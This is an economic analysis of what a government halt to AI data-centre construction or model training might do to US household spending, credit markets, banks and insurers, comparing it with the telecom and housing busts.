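In *Can the AI Folks Save Democracy?*, the economist Dean Baker says he thinks about a quarter of the electorate tolerates President Trump because their 401(k)s are up and the economy isn't doing badly. He expects these voters would quickly desert Trump if their accounts fell sharply, and that Republican members of Congress would then start to oppose him. Baker calls this analysis crude, but if it is right, a president has a strong reason to avoid a halt even if the effect on GDP would be small.

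High share prices have not made most Americans feel well off. In May 2026, when the price-earnings ratio passed 40, the University of Michigan's survey recorded the lowest consumer sentiment in more than 70 years. This suggests that voters give the government little credit for a rising stock market, though they might still punish it if the market fell.

### How a loss of wealth reduces spending

If share prices fall by a quarter, a couple with $1 million in shares loses $250,000. They would cut this year's spending by much less than that, because they meant the money to last for decades. They might postpone a new kitchen or take a cheaper holiday. Economists express the cut in cents per year for each dollar of lost wealth. At 2.7 cents, the couple would spend $6,750 less a year.

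Bigot and Espic explain why rising share prices raise spending, and the same reasons apply in reverse. When share prices fall, households expect to have less money over their lifetimes, find it harder to borrow, and want to save more in case something goes wrong.

In another post on econjared, Bernstein writes that the spending cuts come with a lag and build up over several years. As spending falls, shops, restaurants and travel companies lose sales, and some lay off workers, who in turn spend less.

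Most of this loss would fall on the United States. By Bernstein's rough estimate, imports make up only about 10 percent of consumer spending, so cutting a dollar of spending in restaurants reduces US GDP by much more than cutting a dollar of spending on computer servers. Krugman, Bernstein and Furman agreed that a bust would hurt the US economy mainly through the wealth effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*.

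### How many cents per dollar

Estimates of the wealth effect range from about 1 cent to 5 cents per dollar. Bigot and Espic estimated it by comparing national spending with share prices, using quarterly data from 1990 to 2019 and allowing for income, government benefits, credit and unemployment. Applying their model to 2025, they found that rising household wealth explained about half of that year's 2.1 percent growth in consumption. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) gives the wealth effect behind this result as about 2.7 cents per dollar.

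The weakness of this method is that share prices rise when investors expect the economy to do well, and people who expect the economy to do well spend more even if they own no shares. Some of the apparent wealth effect may therefore be due to optimism.

*Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) avoids much of this problem by comparing different parts of the United States. When the national stock market rises, areas where people own a lot of shares gain more wealth than others. The study found that employment in those areas rose in businesses that serve local customers, but not in industries that sell to the rest of the country. General optimism about the economy should have helped both, so extra spending by local shareholders is a better explanation. The paper estimates that each extra dollar of stock wealth raises spending by 3.2 cents a year. This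 is the most convincing estimate of the wealth effect, but it predates the AI boom.

Economists disagree about how the effect has changed. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper, finds that spending has become more responsive to stock wealth. In Fortune, Ma (2025) reported a rise from less than 2 cents in 2010 to 5 cents.

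Furman thinks households have spent only about 1 cent of each extra dollar of stock wealth since the pandemic, according to Eurasia Review's *Mysteries Of The AI Bubble*. Stock wealth has grown so much in that time that if households were spending 3 cents of each extra dollar, consumption should now be an unusually large share of GDP, and it isn't.

The Eurasia Review article suggests that the missing consumption went into housing. Since the pandemic, the cost of buying a home has risen about 20 percent more than rents. The national accounts treat a home purchase as investment and use rents to estimate the owner's housing consumption, so the extra cost doesn't appear in consumption. If owners think of that cost as spending, consumption is about $530 billion (1.6 percent of GDP) higher than reported. But most American homeowners have fixed-rate mortgages, and those who bought before prices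 rose aren't paying 20 percent more, so the true correction is probably much smaller.

Furman's objection also affects the result for 2025, because Bigot and Espic estimated their model on data that end in 2019. If people now spend less of each dollar of wealth they gain, rising wealth explains much less than half of the growth in consumption.

Other estimates for 2025 vary widely too:

- JPMorgan calculated that AI shares alone had raised consumer spending by $180 billion, or 0.9 percent, over about a year, as Mint reported in November 2025. Consumer spending grew by 5.6 percent before inflation in the year to August, so AI shares would explain about a sixth of that growth.
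- Bernstein assumed that the richest 10 percent spent 2 cents of each dollar they gained. This gave him $140 billion, close to a third of the increase in real consumer spending.
- INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, put the contribution of wealth effects to US growth at only 0.1 percentage points. Bigot and Espic's result implies about 0.7 points, since consumption makes up nearly 70 percent of GDP.

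The number is uncertain, and Bernstein himself has used different values. He assumed 2 cents in that calculation and 3.5 cents in another, where he estimated that a $15 trillion rise in the value of the S&P 500 would eventually add more than $500 billion to spending.

### How much spending a crash would remove

Bivens estimates that households would spend $200 billion less if the price-earnings ratio fell from 40 to 30, a little above its average for 1989 to 2019. If earnings stayed the same, share prices would fall by a quarter, and households would lose $10 trillion of the roughly $40 trillion he estimates they hold in shares. He assumes they would cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost. If they cut it by 2.7 cents, they would spend $270 billion less, or about 0.9 percent of GDP.

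The table repeats the calculation with the other estimates.

| Source of the estimate | Cents per dollar | Lost spending after a $10 trillion loss | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, as reported by Eurasia Review | 1 | $100 billion | 0.3% |
| EPI | 2 | $200 billion | 0.65% |
| Bigot and Espic | 2.7 | $270 billion | 0.9% |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 3.2 | $320 billion | 1.0% |
| Ma | 5 | $500 billion | 1.6% |

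According to Bivens, a $10 trillion loss would be about half as large, adjusted for the size of the economy, as the loss of household wealth in the housing bust between 2006 and 2009. Half of that earlier loss was in housing, and he estimates that people cut their spending two or three times as much for a dollar lost in housing as for a dollar lost in shares.

However, $40 trillion is probably too low for late 2026. The Economist's *Rich and retail investors keep pouring cash into stocks* puts household wealth at nearly six times GDP. GDP is roughly $32 trillion, so household wealth is about $190 trillion. If 35 percent of that is in shares, households own about $65 trillion of them. Some of the difference may come from shares in pension funds, which Bivens may not have counted. Eurasia Review says a 30 percent fall would destroy $24 trillion of stock wealth, which implies a total of $80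 trillion, but that total probably includes American shares owned by foreigners.

Mitra and Rapach examine falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500. The index has fallen by more than 25 percent five times since the mid-twentieth century. The next table shows how much each fall would reduce annual spending, as a percentage of GDP, if households held $65 trillion in shares and had fully adjusted to the loss.

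| Fall in share prices | Households' loss | At 1 cent | At 2 cents | At 2.7 cents | At 3.2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $16 trillion | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 35% | $23 trillion | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| 50% | $33 trillion | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.3% |

Published forecasts are in the same range. Jonathan Millar of Barclays told the Wall Street Journal that a 20 to 30 percent fall in share prices could reduce GDP growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points over about a year. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark* estimated that a fall like the dot-com bust would reduce consumer spending by 1.6 percent of GDP, enough to cause a recession in an economy with a weak labour market. It assumed households would lose 8 percent of their net worth. If shares make up 35 percent of net worth, a 50 percent fall in share prices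 would reduce net worth by 17.5 percent, more than twice that loss.

Halting construction would also directly remove spending worth 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP. If share prices fell 25 percent and households cut spending by 2 to 2.7 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, the total loss would be 1.5 to 2.4 percent of GDP, or about one year's growth. The loss in the first year would be smaller because households adjust their spending slowly.

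Furman is more optimistic. He told the Wall Street Journal that a 30 percent fall in share valuations and a complete stop to data-centre building would not by themselves cause a recession, according to Sky News Arabia's *ماذا لو انفجرت فقاعة الذكاء الاصطناعي في أميركا؟*. The Cailian Press article describes the same scenario as a 30 percent fall in *technology* shares, which would be a much milder shock because they are only part of the market.

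Even if he meant the whole market, his conclusion is reasonable with a wealth effect of 1 cent, because a 30 percent fall would then reduce spending by about 0.6 percent of GDP. At 3 cents, the reduction would be about 1.8 percent, and a recession would be much more likely. Whether a crash in AI shares would cause a recession therefore depends heavily on the size of the wealth effect, which economists have not agreed on.

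Furman's view has some support from 2022, when the value of Americans' shares fell by a quarter relative to GDP and no recession followed. But many households still had savings from the pandemic that year, which probably helped them keep spending.

Smaller falls in share prices would do little damage. Econbrowser considers a case in which share prices do not recover from their fall in autumn 2026, leaving households about $3 trillion poorer. If households cut spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, they would spend about $80 billion less, or 0.25 percent of GDP. Consumption had grown by 2.5 percent over the previous year, so this would slow the economy without making it shrink.

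### What the calculation leaves out

Estimating that spending falls by a few cents for each dollar of lost wealth assumes that nothing else changes. A sudden crash would also frighten people who own no shares. Econbrowser warns that disorder in financial markets raises uncertainty, which reduces demand by itself. A worker who fears for her job may put off buying a car even if her savings are safe in a bank.

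Borrowing can make the fall in prices larger. Some investors buy shares with borrowed money, and their lenders require them to keep a minimum stake of their own. Suppose an investor owns $100,000 of shares, half of them bought with a loan, and her own stake must be at least 30 percent of their value. If prices fall by 35 percent, the shares are worth $65,000 and her stake after the $50,000 loan is $15,000, or 23 percent. The lender then demands more money, which is known as a margin call. If she has no cash, she must sell $15,000 of shares to repay part of the loan. When many investors have to do this at once, prices fall further and more of them receive margin calls. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, warns of similar spirals, in which investors copy one another's selling and losses spread from one market to others.

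Lower share prices also make it more expensive for companies to raise money. If a company's share price halves, it has to sell twice as many new shares to raise the same amount. Lenders may also demand higher interest because they see more risk. Companies that have nothing to do with AI might then cancel factories or hire fewer people. These cuts would be in addition to the wealth effect on household spending.

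If the Federal Reserve cut interest rates after a crash, it would offset some of the fall in spending, because some of the housing and other investment that the boom has crowded out would return. This helps to explain why the rise in share prices accounts for only about 0.3 percent of GDP in Furman's simulation. But lower rates take time to affect spending, and the Federal Reserve might hesitate to cut them quickly while inflation is above its target.

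## Who has lent for the data centres, and where losses would fall

A fall in share prices can cause a recession, but a financial crisis usually requires bad debts as well. The largest AI companies used to borrow so little that bad debts were not a serious worry. Furman (2026), in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, reports that the five biggest spenders spent about half of the cash from their businesses on capital expenditure in 2024, and 95 percent of it over the latest four quarters. New borrowing paid for about 9 percent of their capital expenditure in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

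Other companies now owe much of the debt. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), describes a shift towards leases, joint ventures, private credit and special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to own a project and borrow for it. These arrangements determine who loses money when a project fails, and a halt could make many fail at once.

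### How Meta financed a data centre in Louisiana

Meta is building a very large data centre called Hyperion in Louisiana. In October 2025 it announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would own most of the project. The deal works like this:

1. Meta put the land and the unfinished buildings into a joint venture. Blue Owl's funds own 80 percent of it and Meta owns 20 percent.
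2. A special-purpose vehicle on Blue Owl's side sold roughly $27 billion of bonds. The asset manager Pimco bought the largest part.
3. The joint venture pays for the buildings, power supply and cooling. Meta manages the construction and supplies its own computers.
4. Once the campus is ready, Meta rents all of it. The first lease lasts four years and Meta can extend it. The rent pays the bondholders.
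5. Meta could leave after four years, long before the bonds mature, so it also gave a residual value guarantee. If it leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus has lost too much value, Meta pays compensation up to a cap.

Suppose, using invented amounts, that Meta leaves when the guaranteed value is $20 billion and the campus would sell for only $8 billion. Meta then owes the $12 billion difference, provided the cap is at least that high. The guarantee makes the bonds much safer, but according to Furman they still had to pay 2¼ percentage points more than US government bonds, which comes to about $600 million a year in extra interest on $27 billion.

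This protection might not help the bondholders if the government stopped construction before the campus opened, because the rent and the guarantee both start when the campus begins operating. The special-purpose vehicle would owe $27 billion and own most of an unfinished building site with no tenant. Bondholders would get back the project's unspent cash, the resale value of the site, and anything Meta had promised to pay if it failed to finish the work. Lenders normally ask for such a promise, but contracts often excuse a company when a new law makes the work impossible. The full contracts are private, and Meta's announcement did not say who would pay in that case.

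A ban on training would harm the bondholders much less if the campus were already finished. Meta would owe the same rent whatever it did with the computers, and it could use them to run existing models for its users. If it no longer needed the space, it could leave after four years and pay under the guarantee.

Meta's shareholders would therefore bear most of the loss, including any loss on the computers. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. At that ratio, $27 billion of buildings would hold about $54 billion of equipment.

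| Party | Construction stops | Campus is finished, but the law forbids training |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Loses much of its 20 percent stake and may owe money for not finishing | Owes rent for at least four years, then possibly compensation under the guarantee |
| Blue Owl's funds | Lose most or all of what they invested | Lose little while Meta keeps renting |
| Bondholders | Recover unspent cash, the value of the site and anything Meta owes | Lose little as long as Meta can pay |
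| Builders and equipment suppliers | Lose future orders and perhaps unpaid bills | Lose nothing on this campus |

Bondholders do well in the last column because Meta earns enough from advertising to pay rent even on a building it hardly used. A tenant such as OpenAI has no comparable business to cover its rent, so SB Energy, which is developing a campus for OpenAI in Ohio, obtained guarantees from Nvidia.

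*Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) sets out the terms of Nvidia's guarantees from the companies' filings. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee the value of nine buildings, up to a total of $105 billion. Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is complete and ready for service. Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in January 2028. Even then, Nvidia pays its main compensation only after the tenant has defaulted, the notice periods in the lease have run out and Nvidia has checked the claim.

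If a construction halt began before then, Nvidia would owe nothing under these guarantees, and anyone who had lent against the buildings would have to recover their money from other sources. If a training halt after completion left OpenAI unable to pay its rent, the loss would fall on Nvidia.

### What the Federal Reserve found

The Federal Reserve first looked closely at data-centre borrowing in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, discussed the findings in a speech three days later. The main figures come from the report and the speech, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*, and by Richter (2026), who quotes the speech at length. The seven companies in the first three rows are Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

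| What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt on the seven companies' own balance sheets | More than $800 billion by the end of 2026 |
| Leases the seven have signed but not yet started | More than $1 trillion |
| Their purchase contracts and residual value guarantees | More than $2 trillion |
| Publicly traded debt for advanced computing, all borrowers | More than $1.1 trillion |
| Shares that hyperscalers and chip designers own in smaller AI companies | More than $100 billion |
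| Exposure of the largest US banks | Close to $1 trillion |

These amounts overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. If a developer sells $5 billion of bonds backed by a lease that Microsoft has signed, the bonds appear in the fourth row, and Microsoft's future rent, which will repay them, appears in the second.

EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the seven companies' debt had already passed $800 billion by mid-year, while Barr expected it to do so before the year's end. The figure appears to cover everything these companies have borrowed, which matters more here than the difference in timing. The Irish Times' *Will the US’s gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) counts all of it as AI debt, which probably overstates how much they have borrowed for AI.

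Borrowers issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31 percent of bond borrowing by financially strong companies outside the financial sector in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. Anyone who owns a broad fund of American corporate bonds now lends to AI projects, just as the owner of a stock index fund holds AI shares.

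Barr also described circular financing. He said the stakes hyperscalers and chip designers hold in AI laboratories and young cloud companies are small for the investors but critical for the recipients. The smaller companies must eventually replace this money with revenue from customers. After a training halt they would still have customers, but their suppliers would have much less reason to invest more. A laboratory that needed new money every year to pay its rent could fail within months.

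Suppliers also support weaker customers through guarantees. A young cloud company that can't sell ordinary bonds at an interest rate it can afford may instead borrow against its chips, with a chip designer guaranteeing the lender a minimum resale value. Barr pointed out that such chips may lose value quickly as better ones appear. A construction halt could slow that loss, because existing data centres would face less new competition. A training halt would tend to speed it up by freeing the chips that laboratories now use for that work.

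### Why $3 trillion is a ceiling

The second and third rows of the table add up to the $3 trillion in many headlines. The Reuters story *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) includes the companies' debt in this total, but Lichtenberg and EconoTimes list the debt separately. Barr called the figure a "potential maximum nominal value". It is much larger than any likely loss, for three reasons.

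**The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion figure isn't adjusted for when payments are due.** If a company signs a 15-year lease at $10 billion a year, its nominal obligation is $150 billion. But about $104 billion today, earning 5 percent interest, would cover all the payments. Accountants discount ordinary debt and leases this way, while the $3 trillion is the sum of the raw payments. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports that Barr said this complicates comparisons.

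**The company gets the use of a data centre in exchange for the rent.** If it no longer needs the building and rents it to someone else for $6 billion a year, it loses $4 billion a year, or about $42 billion in today's money. It can also recover some of its spending under many of the purchase contracts. Under a take-or-pay contract, for example, a company pays for a fixed amount of electricity whether or not it uses it, but it can often resell what it doesn't need.

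**Some of the payments may never fall due.** A guarantee costs nothing if the tenant keeps paying. Suppose a company guarantees a building worth $10 billion, the tenant has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the building would then sell for $6 billion. The maximum obligation is $10 billion, but the expected loss is $400 million, which is 10 percent of the $4 billion shortfall.

In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) recalculated the total from the seven companies' filings. Most of it is the companies' own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies make up about 4 percent, or some $120 billion.

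But a halt would bring the losses closer to the ceiling. The 10 percent chance in the example assumes that tenants fail independently, whereas a halt would hit all of them in the same week. It would also lower the resale value of their buildings, because other AI companies that might have moved in would be in trouble too. If the tenant is certain to fail and the building sells for $2 billion, the guarantee costs $8 billion instead of $400 million.

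The law could also move losses from one company to another. A ban on construction might release a hyperscaler from an order for turbines, leaving the turbine maker with half-built machines. A ban on training would be less likely to release a tenant from a lease, because the tenant could still legally use the building.

Still, the largest companies could pay a great deal. Van Nieuwerburgh expects five of them to spend more than $800 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. A construction halt would stop most of that spending, and one year's savings would roughly equal the total balance-sheet debt of the seven companies in the Federal Reserve's report. They would also save money in an ordinary bust, but they would be losing AI customers at the same time. In a halt they would keep those customers, many of whom would have no other provider to switch to. The exceptions are companies that borrowed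 expecting to grow, the largest of which is Oracle.

### What it costs to insure Oracle and CoreWeave

The price of a credit default swap, which compensates the buyer if a borrower defaults, reflects how worried investors are about that borrower. According to Furman, insuring Oracle's debt at the end of November 2026 cost about 3 percent of the insured amount per year, roughly four times as much as a year earlier. Insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about 12 percent per year.

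These prices imply a rough chance of default. If lenders recovered 40 cents per dollar after a default, the insurer would lose the other 60 cents. At a fee of 12 percent, it would break even if CoreWeave had a 20 percent chance of defaulting each year, since 60 percent of 20 is 12. The same calculation gives 5 percent for Oracle. Insurers also want to be paid for taking the risk, so they probably think default is less likely than these figures suggest.

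CoreWeave issued unsecured bonds at 9.6 percent interest, and by late November their price had fallen so far that a new buyer would earn about 15 percent. CoreWeave can hardly afford to issue more of them at that rate. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some lenders have become reluctant to take on more AI debt and that companies have shelved planned bond sales. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029.

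Some of the weakest companies could therefore default even without a halt. If a government ordered a halt in 2027, people would probably blame it for failures that would have happened anyway.

The prices also show how much depends on a few customers. Oracle borrows heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, so its lenders depend on OpenAI paying its rent, as do those who lend for the Ohio campus. Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* describes a November paper by Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su that maps such links. A bank that lends to ten project companies may think it has spread its risk, even though the money to repay all ten loans comes from two or three tenants. In the paper's model of an AI disappointment, private losses were roughly 30 percent smaller when missed payments could not spread between the main companies.

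### How losses would reach banks, insurers and pension funds

Americans' pension funds and life insurers may have lent money to data centres, usually through private credit.

Suppose a data centre costs $100 million. Its owners put in $30 million, and a private credit fund lends the other $70 million. The fund raises $35 million of that from pension funds and insurers and borrows $35 million from a bank. If the project fails and the building is sold, the proceeds go first to the bank, then to the fund's investors, and last to the owners.

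| Who put in the money | Amount | Loss if the building sells for $50 million | Loss if it sells for $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Pension funds and insurers | $35 million | $20 million | $35 million |
| Bank | $35 million | None | $10 million |

The bank loses nothing until the building has lost almost two-thirds of its value. A half-built site could easily lose that much in a construction halt. But a real fund makes many loans, mostly to businesses other than data centres, and the bank has a claim on all of them. Furman reports that business development companies, which make a large share of private credit loans, have about one dollar of debt for every dollar of investors' money, the same ratio as in this example.

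The Federal Reserve found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private funds hold the riskier parts of this debt. It put the largest banks' exposure at close to $1 trillion, but this includes loans to electricity companies and to very safe borrowers such as Microsoft. If borrowers defaulted on 5 percent of the total and the banks recovered nothing, the banks would lose about $50 billion. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements after hypothetical losses of over $550 billion. The largest banks could therefore survive heavy losses on AI lending, though a recession would cause them other losses at the same time.

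Insurers and pension funds could also take heavy losses without collapsing. A bank can fail in days because its depositors can all withdraw their money at once. Workers generally can't take money out of a pension fund before they retire, and life insurance customers often pay a charge if they withdraw early. The losses would appear slowly, as lower pensions, higher contributions from employers or weaker insurers.

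But insurers and pension funds are also among the largest buyers of corporate bonds. If AI losses made them cautious, an airline or a food company with no connection to data centres would have to pay more to borrow. Banks would also have less to lend to others, because companies that can't sell bonds usually draw on credit lines that banks promised them in better times.

It is also hard to know who would lose money. Perera found a clause in Nvidia's Ohio guarantees that allows a landlord to sell a building and keep the right to Nvidia's compensation. If the tenant later failed, Nvidia would pay the previous owner, while the new owner and its bank would have an empty building. No one has used the clause so far, but a lender who hasn't read it could wrongly believe that Nvidia protects a loan. Barr warned that such opacity can make a sell-off worse, because investors who don't know where the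 losses are may refuse to lend to anyone who might have them.

### $50 billion now, or $2 trillion later

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that lenders would lose about $50 billion if the AI boom ended now. If borrowing grows as he expects, the losses could reach $2 trillion in a few years.

The first number is small, at about 0.16 percent of GDP. A 25 percent fall in share prices would cost American households roughly 300 times as much. The small size makes sense because he and Su found that the owners of existing projects have put in a lot of their own money, which they would lose before the lenders lost anything. The largest companies have also promised to cover part of any remaining losses.

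The second number depends on a forecast by Van Nieuwerburgh, who expects companies to invest about $10.3 trillion in American AI data centres and their power supply between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6 percent of GDP a year, more than in any of the great American infrastructure booms. In the model he built with Su, debt funds nearly 60 percent of the expansion. If that share applied to the whole $10.3 trillion, the debt would total about $6 trillion, and a $2 trillion loss would be a third of it. Losing that much would be a very bad outcome, but it is possible because the loans are secured by specialised buildings and ageing chips.

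The forecast could be wrong, because lenders are already turning weak borrowers away and builders may not find enough electricity. In the forecast, companies complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, which would use about as much electricity as all American homes do now. If they build half as much, there will be much less debt to lose. The $2 trillion is best read as a warning about where the present course leads, since it comes with no estimate of how likely the losses are.

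Loan losses of $50 billion, the lower estimate, would hurt some funds and ruin some borrowers, but they couldn't by themselves bring down the American banking system. Losses of $2 trillion, the higher estimate and about 6 percent of GDP, might bring it down. The argument that a halt would cause a financial crisis is therefore weak for a halt in late 2026, but it could become strong within a few years if the borrowing continues.

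### Whether it could become another 2008

Furman thinks an AI bust probably would not turn into a crisis like that of 2008, mainly because everyone is already worried. In 2006 many people thought houses were too expensive, but hardly anyone doubted the top-rated securities that banks had made from mortgages. Financial firms used these securities as collateral for loans that they had to renew every night. When the securities turned out to be unsafe, lenders stopped renewing the loans and the firms ran out of money. Furman thinks that without these securities, the housing bust would have badly hurt home building but not caused a financial crisis.

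His second reason is leverage. Before 2008, firms that held the risky assets had borrowed $30 or $40 or more for each dollar of their own. A firm with $1 of its own and $30 of debt owns $31 of assets, so a fall of just over 3 percent in their value wipes out its own dollar. A business development company with $1 of debt for each dollar of its own can lose half of its assets before its lenders lose anything. It has also borrowed for longer periods, so its lenders can't all withdraw their money overnight. Households are safer too, because their debt has fallen from about 98 percent of GDP in 2008 to 66 percent.

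Others who have looked at the borrowing mostly agree. New York Fed (2026) minutes record that a group of outside advisers saw no sign in May of the complex, layered securities that appeared before earlier crises. John Williams, who heads the New York Fed, said in August that he was not so worried about the borrowing "right now", because companies with high earnings were managing it (The Star, *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now*, 2026). Both statements are several months old, and weaker companies have borrowed more since.

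Furman's point about leverage is stronger than his point about nervousness. The high price of insuring CoreWeave's debt shows that investors are careful with the weakest borrowers. They may be less careful with assets that look safe, as they were in 2006. Today these might include bonds that rely on a hyperscaler's lease, or private loans that no one trades and that funds value themselves. Nervous lenders may also protect themselves by refusing to renew a loan, and the borrower may then default. The prices for insuring debt mainly reflect the risk that AI disappoints commercially, and perhaps a small chance of a legal ban. If a government seriously prepared a ban, lenders would have to reassess even the projects they now consider sound.

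Furman says that he is nervous, that the risks are growing, and that economic models are poor at finding this kind of problem. His post supports the claim that a crisis is unlikely today, but it doesn't show that one will still be unlikely after three more years of borrowing.

Barr is also less concerned about direct losses on the debt, which he calls "still-limited", than about hedge funds. These funds buy shares and bonds with borrowed money, much of it from large banks. If AI shares fell sharply, margin calls would force the funds to sell whatever they could, including assets unrelated to AI. If a fund collapsed before it had sold enough, its banks would bear the rest of the loss. Banks lost more than $10 billion when the investment firm Archegos failed in March 2021, and about half of that fell on Credit Suisse.

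A halt could set off such forced sales even if no data centre defaulted, because share prices would fall as soon as the government announced the halt. Barr thinks the large banks' capital would do much to contain the damage, but he wants regulators to keep watching which clients have made large bets on AI. The Federal Reserve could also lend to banks during a panic, which works well when banks are sound but short of cash.

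Jeremy Stein, a Harvard economist and former Federal Reserve governor, considers a repeat of 2008 unlikely but thinks the damage could exceed that of the dot-com bust. The argument against a repeat of 2008 is much the same as Furman's: banks have more capital, and the funds that hold the risky loans have borrowed less. The argument that the damage could exceed that of the dot-com bust is that this boom relies more on debt and households have more of their wealth in shares. A halt could then cause a worse recession than the one in 2001, with tight credit for companies outside AI, while the large banks stayed open.

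## What earlier investment busts did to the economy

The United States has overbuilt railways, telecom networks and houses, and each boom ended in a collapse of investment. The telecom bust led to the mild recession of 2001, while the railway and housing busts brought bank failures and years of high unemployment. The AI boom resembles each of these in some ways, so its size, speed and borrowing need separate comparisons.

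Those busts show how much a sudden stop in investment can harm the economy. American governments ordered stops in 2010 and 2020, and those two cases are a test of the political claim that no government knowingly accepts such harm.

### How large the AI boom is beside earlier ones

Van Nieuwerburgh measures each boom by the average share of GDP invested in it each year. News reports give different figures for AI because he has revised his estimate twice. In March 2026 he estimated 2.8 percent a year for 2025 to 2032, and in September he raised that to 3.6 percent. In October he lowered it to 3.2 percent, or about $9 trillion in total, according to The Indian Express' *AI’s trillion-dollar bet*.

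His figures for the earlier booms also changed between the first two drafts. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) and EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) give the later figures.

| Boom | March draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, to 1890 | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
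| Telecom and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| AI, 2025–2032 (forecast) | 2.8% | 3.6% (3.2% in October) |

AI ranks first in both drafts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Van Nieuwerburgh told an interviewer in October that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases. He said the railway figure might be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes chips, their closest equivalent in a data centre. Computing equipment, most of it chips, accounts for two-thirds of a data centre's cost. Without that equipment, AI investment would average about 1.1 percent of GDP, half the railway figure.

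In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compares the peaks and speeds of investment booms. He reports that forecasters expect hyperscaler capital expenditure to rise from 1.4 percent of GDP in 2025 to roughly 3 percent in each year from 2027 to 2029.

| | Telecom | Housing | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak share of GDP | 1.2% (2000) | 6.6% (2005) | 3.1% (forecast for 2027) |
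| Rise over the boom, in percentage points | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Fastest rise per year, in percentage points | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

Slok stresses the last two rows because growth depends on how much the share changes. He warns that a boom that builds this fast can unwind as quickly. A legal halt to construction would stop in weeks what disappointed investors might cut over two or three years.

But Slok counts everything the hyperscalers spend. If about 70 percent of that goes to data centres in the United States, and imports make up 50 to 75 percent of the American part, spending on domestic goods and services rises by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points of GDP between 2025 and 2027. That is 0.15 to 0.3 points a year, which is slower than housing and faster than telecom only at the upper end. The housing figures need much less correction because home builders employ local workers and buy most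 of their materials in the United States.

Other measures also make AI look less exceptional. In a chart by the asset manager Vanguard, the AI boom is the fastest of four investment booms but not the largest. AI investment rises by about 1.1 percentage points in three to four years. Telecom investment took five to six years to rise by a similar amount, and investment in railways and post-war car manufacturing rose slightly more in about five. In the national accounts, all investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4.4 percent of GDP in mid-2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), just below the peak of 4.6 percent in late 2000, and it has almost certainly passed that peak since.

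### Why the telecom bust was mild and the housing bust was not

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. When investors lost confidence, the companies stopped building and many went bankrupt. WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in American history up to then.

Much of the loss fell on shareholders and bondholders. Most pension funds and mutual funds had not borrowed to buy these stocks and bonds, so they could lose money without defaulting on a lender. Banks also lost money on telecom loans, but no large American bank failed.

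Home building also helped replace the lost work. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent during 2001, and families took out cheap mortgages to buy houses. Home building kept growing as a share of GDP until 2005.

When home building itself collapsed, no other industry was large enough to replace it. Home building's share of GDP fell from 6.2 percent in early 2006 to 3 percent at the end of 2008, and Slok thinks this made that recession severe. Almost all the lost work was domestic. By comparison, if telecom investment fell only by as much as it had risen, the drop was about 0.4 percent of GDP.

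A construction halt in late 2026 would cause a direct loss of 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP. That is larger than the telecom loss but only a sixth to a third of the loss in home building. However, it would happen all at once, while the loss in home building took almost three years.

The banks failed because they and other financial firms had borrowed heavily, and for short periods, to buy mortgage securities. The size of the fall in construction doesn't explain the failures.

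| | Telecom bust | Housing bust | AI construction halt in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss of building work | About 0.4% of GDP | 3.2% of GDP | 0.5–1% of GDP |
| Who held the risky debt | Bond funds, pension funds, insurers, some banks | Banks and investment firms | Private funds, insurers, bond funds, with banks behind them |
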